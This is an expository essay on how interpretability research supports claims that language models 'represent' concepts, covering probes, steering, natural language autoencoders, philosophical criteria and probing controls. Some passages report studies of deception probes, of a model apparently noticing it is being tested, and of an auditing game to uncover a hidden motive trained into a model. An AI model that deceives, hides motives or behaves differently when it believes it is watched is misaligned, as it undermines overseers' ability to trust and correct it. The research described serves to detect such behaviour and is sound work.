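# Graded claims about what language models represent internally

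## What it means to say that a model represents something

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Interpretability is the study of what the network computes between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers often report that a model "represents" something, such as a user's nationality, the truth of a sentence or an intention to deceive. The word comes from ordinary talk about minds, maps and pictures, but in interpretability papers the claim is based on measurements of numbers inside the network. These measurements differ enough that the same word can describe quite different findings in two papers.

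### Activations and how researchers read them

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly with information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The smallest models that Keeman (2026) examined in *Whether, Not Which*, a paper on how models process emotional text, have 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation, so a passage of a hundred tokens yields more than three million unlabeled numbers.

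An activation is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and we can measure how far the point lies along any direction in that space. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, such as "desperate", they had the model write short stories about a character who feels it, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is the direction for that emotion. Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and summing the products gives a number that is higher the further the activation lies in that direction. Some concepts need several directions, which together make up a concept subspace.

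A probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from activations with labels, such as "deceptive" and "honest". Training sets the weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for activations *h* with one label and low for those with the other. Researchers then test the probe on examples that it did not see in training and usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated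 any answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

Probes need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, and name each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. (The word is a trap: as *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out, interpretability papers also use "feature" for the property in the input that the direction responds to.)

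An intervention goes beyond observation by changing the activations and checking what happens to the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe a standard example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature named "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". This observation didn't show whether the feature affected the answer. When the researchers suppressed the feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

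Steering is a common intervention in which the researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs. If the output then shifts as one would expect from the direction's name, the direction has some influence on the output.

### How papers word their results

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is a good source of examples of this vocabulary, because its method describes activations in plain English. The researchers write that these descriptions suggest that Claude Opus 4.6, halfway through a rhyme, "represents a plan to end the couplet with 'rabbit'". In another experiment, they report that "the model strongly encodes the reward information" at a particular token, and also that "the model knows even numbers are rewarded". Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural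 Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

The method uses two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be true, or even legible. They are legible because both copies first learned from text summaries by another Claude model, and because training penalizes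 drifting away from that style.

The evidence for a statement like "represents a plan" therefore has to come from elsewhere, and in the couplet example it came from steering the model. The researchers edited the description of the activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with garbled results. In the reward experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description gave a steering direction that produced odd answers more often than a random direction did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but they object to calling it a belief, because a representation of the task's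 instructions, or a plain tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the same steering in the same way.

The evidence is weaker for the most striking claim in the announcement. Anthropic reports that the descriptions show Claude to be aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check the readings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The readings mostly changed as predicted, but Šekrst and Geld reply that they would also have done so if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompts looked. The percentage also depends on a chosen counting rule. A transcript counts as "aware" if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens mentions testing,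 and the paper warns against treating the figure as the model's degree of belief.

In a more practical check, an auditing game, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it. The tool is evidently useful for forming hypotheses, but any single sentence it produces may be false, and the descriptions do contain inventions, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a public version of the tool for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims to false ones, one at a time, and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for about 2% of the claims, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to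 1. The test is insensitive, so 2% is a lower bound, but the reconstruction clearly depends mostly on the general drift of the text. In later work, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, score the information in a description separately from whether the context supports its claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report extensions that reduce false claims, but also find that extended training can make some auditing results worse.

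Claims based on ordinary probes also shift between stronger and weaker verbs. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "know" in its title and the more modest "encode" in its abstract. The evidence is the AUROC of a small classifier, not always a linear one, that predicts whether an intermediate answer is correct. The word "know" does not convey how much that score can drop on a different kind of problem. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on further problems of that kind but 0.56, not far above chance, on logic questions.

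### Surface features and semantic content

A high score on a probe does not show what the probe responds to, which could be a surface feature or semantic content. A surface feature is a property of a text's wording or format, such as a particular word, a negation or the layout of a prompt. Semantic content is what the text says, which can stay the same when the wording changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues used a template that separates meaning from wording fairly well: "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." With 500 in the gap, the sentence reports a normal dose, and with 15,000 it reports a dangerous overdose, though almost every word is the same. The same overdose can be reported in almost entirely different words: "My back was hurting, so I have swallowed thirty 500-milligram paracetamol tablets." Paracetamol is the drug in Tylenol. A reading that followed semantic content would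 separate the two template sentences and group the two overdose sentences together, while one that followed wording would do the opposite. In the experiment, the scores for emotions such as fear changed with the dose.

The line between representing wording and representing meaning is not sharp. A model has access to meaning only through tokens, and identical input produces identical activations, so any difference in a reading of those activations must come from a difference in wording, even if only a number changes. Wording is also good evidence of meaning. People write "devastated" mostly when they are describing something sad, and a reader who ignored the word would understand less. An experiment can establish how far a reading depends on particular cues and whether it persists without them.

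Earlier work had found emotion in models' activations using texts full of words like "furious". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, instead wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone. One describes a table set for two with an untouched plate and a small urn. In all six models, probes told the emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes for which of eight emotions a scene conveyed did 1% to 7% worse than on texts with the emotion words left in, and the loss was smaller in the larger models. The probes therefore didn't need emotion words to detect that a passage was emotional, but those words helped slightly in identifying which emotion it was. However, other words in the scenes, such as "urn", are also associated with particular emotions, so removing the emotion words rules out only one explanation based on wording.

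### Four questions in "the model represents deception"

A safety researcher who writes that "the model represents deception" could be answering any of four questions: whether someone can read deception out of the activations, whether that reading follows the meaning of the text, how much of the representation it accounts for, and whether the model uses it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

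The easiest claim to show is that information can be read out of a model's activations. This takes labelled examples, a probe and a good score on new examples. Some deception probes have AUROCs above 0.95. A good score shows that the label is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing research between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but caution that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires careful thought.

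A probe may track something other than the meaning of its label if that other thing varied along with the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe for truth could equally be a probe for the answer the task prescribes, if its training examples all come from settings where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. Similarly, the probe behind Kirin's result might only detect hard puzzles. On a second set of questions, the model's confidence together with simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the probe did. When a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle were compared, which rules out difficulty as an explanation, the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a language model trained to read only the visible tokens did about as well, so much of what the probe picked up was available in the wording.

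An AUROC also doesn't measure size. If deceptive and honest passages differ by a tiny but perfectly consistent amount along one direction out of 2,048, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 even though that direction accounts for only a thousandth of the variation in the activations. A probe can also catch outright lies but miss misleading omissions, which the model may encode elsewhere. The fraction of variance explained in Anthropic's work does measure size, but for the whole activation rather than for any one concept.

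Being able to decode a feature from a model does not imply that the model relies on it when making predictions, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) state in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. Many philosophers would not call a state a "representation" if nothing in the system uses it. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping a model's reasoning once their classifier assigned high confidence to an answer saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". This is a fair conclusion about when the models stop reasoning, but the information might still affect the reasoning in some other way.

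Sofroniew and colleagues have more direct evidence of influence. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The steering was strong, at half the typical length of an activation, so the experiment is better evidence that these directions can affect the model's choices than of how much they do so without steering. There is some evidence on that second point too. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a direction's ordinary readings tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with it tended to change those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85.

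## Conditions for representation and which of them come in degrees

Philosophers were debating which inner states count as representations long before language models existed, and most of them require more than correlation. A fast heartbeat correlates with excitement, but few people would say the heart represents excitement in the way a mind does. Recently, several philosophers have drawn on these debates to list conditions that an experimenter can check in a language model. The lists overlap with the four questions about deception above, but they differ on some points that affect whether a claim about representation can be partly true.

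### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. She proposes that the activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She then ties each of these three criteria to a probe.

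The information criterion requires a probe to predict the property well on new examples. It is based on mutual information, *I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)*, where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property *Z* before seeing the activation *h*, and *H(Z|h)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If *Z* is grammatical number and half the nouns in a dataset are plural, *H(Z)* is 1 bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalizes putting low probability on the right answer, cannot be lower than *H(Z|h)*. A loss of 0.3 bits therefore means that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about number, give or take sampling error. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might exist.

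The use criterion requires an intervention that Harding calls *ablate*. It must make probes' predictions of the property less certain while barely changing other probes' predictions of other properties. Nobody knows how the downstream layers extract the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them and requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

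The intervention must change the output "in the way one would expect". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If ablating number splits the probability evenly between them, the model was probably using number to choose the verb. If the result is 99% "was" and 1% "were", the prediction may be worse, but the model still prefers a singular verb, so the intervention has damaged something else.

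The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other properties, and check whether the model rates the sentence more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

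No real experiment can fully meet these conditions, since there is no end to the probes and other properties one would have to check. Harding treats them as an ideal that experiments approach more or less closely. Researchers can get closer, for example, by training several probes or by comparing the side effects of their intervention with those of a random change of the same size. Experiments therefore support claims about representation to different degrees, and in Harding's view, how much support is enough depends on what one wants to explain.

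### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address the narrower question of when a model has an internal state that works like a belief. They look for a way that the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to determine what it writes. They set four requirements, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

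Accuracy means that the probe's marks should mostly be right on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. A model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs, so one might prefer to require reasonableness instead. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model performs well. A probe with a high score may still be tracking something that only correlates with truth. The statements in a usable test set have to be uncontroversial, so the true ones are also those that most Westerners believe and that anyone can verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of a published method for reading truth fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

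Coherence means that the marks of true and false should be consistent with one another. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" is marked true, "the dog is to the left of the cup" should be too, and the negation of either should be marked false. One can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but "even" and "odd" shouldn't both be marked true. Coherence is not enough to single out truth, because many other properties are also coherent, including, roughly, being believed by most Westerners.

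Uniformity means that one way of reading the marks should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that depends partly on the tools available. A better method of reading activations might reveal a consistent pattern that a single linear probe does not.

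The last requirement, use, resembles Harding's, but it is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes a noun from plural to singular, the verb should change too, but the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. A deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but its output is quite different.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet each of the four requirements to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

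### Yetman's dispute with Harding

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, but doesn't claim they are necessary. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behavior. Yetman's usual example is a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does in relation to ink depends on the map.

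Yetman disagrees with Harding about whether representation is relative to a task. Harding's criteria always refer to a particular task, so they can establish only that a model represents a property for that task. Yetman thinks this explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between any other two points in the city, and a representation should likewise help explain behavior on any task where the property matters. This seems to match what people usually mean by "representation". But an experimenter still has to pick a task, and a result on one task supports only a claim about that task until someone has tried others.

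The other disagreement is about misrepresentation. Harding wants representations to explain a model's successes and misrepresentations to explain its failures. Yetman replies that an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map that is right only about the highways is as good as a perfect one, while someone who holds a perfect map upside down will get lost. These cases are a problem for Harding's test, since correcting the side streets on the first map wouldn't help the driver. They are less of a problem for the criterion itself, which requires only that errors be possible. Harding also accepts that an error doesn't always make performance worse.

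Dropping the criterion also has a drawback. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, revive a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog or a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, then it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the person who sees the horse hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, a direction in a language model might respond both to lies and to short stories about liars. Calling the second response an error assumes the direction stands for lying, which the correlations alone can't establish. Landau and Keren explain one influential answer, which is that a state's content depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it.

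### What one would measure for each condition

Most of the conditions on these three lists admit of degree, though a few have a yes-or-no question at their core.

| Condition | Does it come in degrees? | What one would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, from zero upwards | Mutual information in bits, or a probe's performance on new examples |
| Exploitability | Partly: the system can exploit the information or it can't, but some formats are easier to read | The simplest kind of probe that succeeds |
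| Use | Yes | How much the output worsens, in the expected way, without the information |
| Causal role | Partly: a state has one or it doesn't, but its size varies | How much the output changes after an intervention on the state |
| Robust behavior | Yes | The range of tasks and conditions in which the behavior persists |
| Misrepresentation | The possibility of error is yes or no | How often errors occur, and how much the output improves when one corrects them |
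| Accuracy | Yes | The share of uncontroversial statements that the probe classifies correctly |
| Coherence | Yes | How often readings conflict across rewordings, negations and combinations |
| Uniformity | Yes | How well one probe works on subjects that its training left out |

For the information condition, Yetman requires only that the amount of information be above zero. Yetman also points out that almost everything correlates a little with almost everything else. The condition is therefore easy to meet, and we learn more from the amount of information than from whether there is any.

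Yetman thinks that no single standard of robustness fits every case. When BERT was tested on whether one sentence followed from another, it relied partly on a shortcut. It tended to answer yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. This shortcut works on many standard datasets but fails on one that researchers built to defeat it. Whether the behavior counts as robust depends on whether the goal is to explain BERT's scores on the standard datasets or its grasp of language in general.

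### Whether unused information represents anything

Even if every condition came in degrees, a high score on one might not make up for a zero on another. Suppose a probe reads deception perfectly from some layer, but nothing downstream responds to the information it reads. On an account that requires use, this layer doesn't represent deception at all, even weakly. Similarly, if nothing downstream responded to information about the user's hostility, the explanation "the model changed its answer because it represented the user as hostile" would be false, however well a probe could detect hostility.

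Herrmann and Levinstein's approach suggests a reply, because they judge talk of beliefs partly by how useful it is to people trying to understand the model, and usefulness has no sharp lower limit. They conclude that if a model doesn't meet their conditions, attributing beliefs to it would be unhelpful "or, at least, significantly less helpful".

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, go further and doubt that there is one correct place for the threshold. They find that neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use three notions of representation, which require a state to carry information, to carry information the system can use, or to be used by the system. A decodable but unused state qualifies under the first two, and which notion to adopt depends on the research question. Their example is a person who has memorized a phrase in a foreign language by sound alone.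 The memory does not affect how the person responds to speakers of the language until the person learns what the phrase means, but someone studying how the person learns has good reason to be interested in it earlier. Similarly, engineers who build a device to read brain signals need the signals to be decodable, whether or not the brain currently uses them. An outside monitor that reads a language model's activations likewise needs them to be decodable, whether or not the model uses them.

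Researchers sometimes rely on a less demanding notion of representation in print than in their own thinking. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion they relied on when thinking about representations and which they relied on in print. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and nobody reported relying on a more demanding notion in print than in their thinking.

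The reply works against a general rule that unused information never counts as a representation, but a claim about why a model behaves as it does still requires that the model use the information. A threshold at zero effect is also difficult to apply. Yetman imagines a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved the house, although both were causes. Neural networks have a lot of this kind of redundancy, so an ablation that doesn't change the output may have removed one of two sufficient causes. On the other hand, a large enough disturbance to the activations will usually change the output somehow. Anyone who insists on a threshold therefore has to specify how large an effect counts as use, and on which tasks.

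### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to work out what personality tests measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists assume test scores reflect but can't observe directly. No single observation settles how prone to anxiety a person is, so psychologists have no perfect standard to compare the test with. Construct validity concerns how well the evidence as a whole supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

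In an imaginary example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, although one would expect some if the test measured ambition. Together, these findings support the anxiety interpretation much better than the sweating alone did.

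Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence involved here. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other things. They argue that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, and that separating the two requires measuring more than one trait by more than one method. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but only at 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The word-association test was unreliable, which explains part of the gap, but the ratings also seem to have reflected general opinions of a classmate more than courtesy in particular.

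A probe's score reflects both the concept and the kind of text the researchers used. A deception probe would have convergent evidence if it agreed with a second probe trained on a quite different kind of lie. It would have discriminant evidence if it gave low scores to honest passages with the same tone and subject as the lies. Researchers can collect some of this discriminant evidence by editing texts so that only one property changes.

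Cronbach and Meehl also warn against results that are too good. An intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because bright younger children should overlap with less bright older ones. By the same reasoning, we should be somewhat suspicious of a probe that separates transcripts in which a model was told to lie from those in which it was told to be honest with a perfect AUROC. A model can ignore either instruction, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

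Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, writes that "validity is a matter of degree, not all or none". Messick defines it as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score, so validity belongs to an interpretation, not to the test. A probe may give good evidence that a passage is about lying but poor evidence that the model is lying. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick includes the consequences of using a score in the concept of validity. A deception probe might be good enough to pick out transcripts for a person to read, but not to block a model's answers automatically.

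### Three meanings of "graded"

These writers grade different things. Herrmann and Levinstein grade how fully a state meets a condition. One example is the strength of an encoding, meaning how much the activations differ when the concept is present. Campbell and Fiske are concerned with how much of a score is due to the trait and how much to something else. For a probe, this is the share of its score that comes from the concept rather than a correlate. Harding and Messick mostly grade the support for a claim, which determines how confident we should be in it.

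An invented example shows how these can differ. Researchers train a probe for threatening messages in each of three models. Threatening messages tend to contain more swearing, so the researchers also compare threatening and harmless messages with the same amount of swearing. They measure every difference in standard deviations of the probe's score.

In model A, threatening messages score 4 higher than harmless ones on average, but 2 higher when both contain the same amount of swearing. In model B, the difference is 0.5 whether or not the amount of swearing is the same. Both results come from thousands of messages by many writers. With swearing held equal, model A encodes threat four times as strongly as model B, even though swearing accounts for half of the original difference in model A and none of it in model B.

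In model C, threatening messages score 4 higher with or without the adjustment, so model C appears to do best on both counts. However, this result comes from six pairs of messages by the same writer, who may tend to write threats that are short or in the second person, so we should be least confident in the claim about model C. Testing it on more messages by other writers could greatly raise that confidence without any change in how the model encodes threats.

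## Decoding a concept and comparing the score with controls

A probe is a trained model, so its score depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe has learned about the task. Suppose a probe has to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a probe can easily tell from an activation which word it belongs to. A flexible probe could therefore memorize each word's usual label, such as noun for "table" and verb for "bring", and score well on activations that contain no grammatical information beyond the word's identity. To judge a score, we need to know how well the probe would have done with less information.

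### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize such a dictionary. Their control task uses the same activations and the same 45 part-of-speech tags as the real task, but makes the tags meaningless:

1. Draw a tag at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags coming up more often.
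2. Give every occurrence of a word its tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these tags and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The difference is called control-task selectivity, or selectivity for short. Since the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

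Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. They reported the following accuracies, in percent.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | Layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
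| Linear | Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may just come from memorizing better. Its extra flexibility also led to mistakes in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where it often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined the final "s" with the signs of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

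The probe on layer 1 is more accurate than the probe on layer 2 (97.2 to 96.6) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. The untrained network, which puts random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, supports this. Its probe has almost the same accuracy as layer 2's but is much better at predicting random tags. Comparing accuracy alone could therefore make it look as if layer 2 had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

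Selectivity is the score for a property minus the score for random labels, and it can be negative even if the model encodes the property. Wang and colleagues, who define decodability as selectivity, found negative values throughout the training of two small models for two properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on grammatically, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The random labels are much easier to decode because they depend only on the word, while these properties depend on the whole sentence. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so the models were evidently making them easier to decode.

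The control can also show that a high score means very little. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a 2026 study of six models, a nonlinear probe put the correct color of an object among its ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. A control probe did as well or better, scoring 88% on one model where the original probe scored 82%. There were only about eight colors, so the probes could do well by learning which answers were common.

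Many recent papers use a weaker control, shuffling the labels across examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling lowered a three-way probe's accuracy from 69–91%, depending on the model, to about 33%, which is chance. Hewitt and Liang instead assign random tags to words that recur in the test sentences, so memorizing the tags improves the probe's test accuracy. Memorizing shuffled labels doesn't help on new examples, so even a very flexible probe should score at chance. Shuffling is therefore useful for catching mistakes in the evaluation, but it is a poor measure of the probe's capacity to memorize.

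Neither control rules out that the probe relies on surface features. A probe that only detects a telltale word can easily beat one trained on random labels, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Why "contains information" is too weak a claim

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection to probing. They argued that if a probe's score estimates mutual information, as in Harding's information criterion, then we know before training any probe that the activations contain as much information about a property as the sentence does. Let *S* be a sentence, *h* the activations that a model computes from it, and *Z* a property such as the part of speech of the third word. Computing *h* from *S* cannot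 add information about *Z*, so *I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;S)*. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very plausible for long lists of real numbers. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain at least as much information about *Z* as the sentence does, and *I(Z;h) = I(Z;S)*.

The claim "this layer contains information about deception" is true of almost any layer if one can tell from the text whether it is deceptive. It is usually true of an untrained network too. It would be true even if we replaced every sentence with a unique serial number, an example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021).

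Pimentel and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a probe has found information or merely learned the task, and that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the best probe they can train. They also object to control tasks because the ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

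Pimentel and colleagues compare the activations with a vector for the word on its own, which is the same in every sentence, instead of using random labels as the control. A multilingual version of BERT gave more information about parts of speech than these word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. In the other six languages the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the activations also determine the word, but the probes had limited training data and the word vectors were easier to learn from. So this attempt to measure the amount of information partly measured how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

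### Measuring ease of extraction

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but this is no help to a reader who can't decrypt it. They therefore limit the reader to a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. *H_V(Z|h)* is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees the activations, and *H_V(Z)* is the lowest it can achieve without seeing them. The usable information is the difference:

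*I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)*

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If *V* is a smaller family, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. Suppose half the messages in a dataset are threats, so without the activations there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a message is a threat. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.9 bits at layer 2 and 0.4 bits at layer 12, the linearly usable information has risen from 0.1 to 0.6 bits. This happens even though the later layer can't contain more information about threats than the text.

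The result depends on the family of probes. If the model encodes a property in a complicated way, a linear probe might find almost no usable information about it while a larger probe finds plenty. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, so researchers should explain their choice.

Description-length probing measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations by how few bits are needed to send the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to implement, she first sends the labels for a small block, here 0.1% of the data, uncompressed. With 45 possible tags, this takes log₂ 45, or about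 5.5, bits per label. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. If the probe gives the correct label of a new example probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit if *p* is 0.5 and almost 0 if *p* is 0.99. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

Code length can reveal differences between tasks that accuracy misses. On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. By accuracy, the random tags look better encoded, but they took 302 kilobits to send, while the real tags took 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all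 ten.

Measured by description length, the real part-of-speech tags are easier to learn from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, taking 96 kilobits rather than 115. But random tags are also easier to learn from layer 1, taking 515 kilobits rather than 717. Whether layer 1 represents parts of speech better therefore depends on whether it should get credit for making the word easy to identify.

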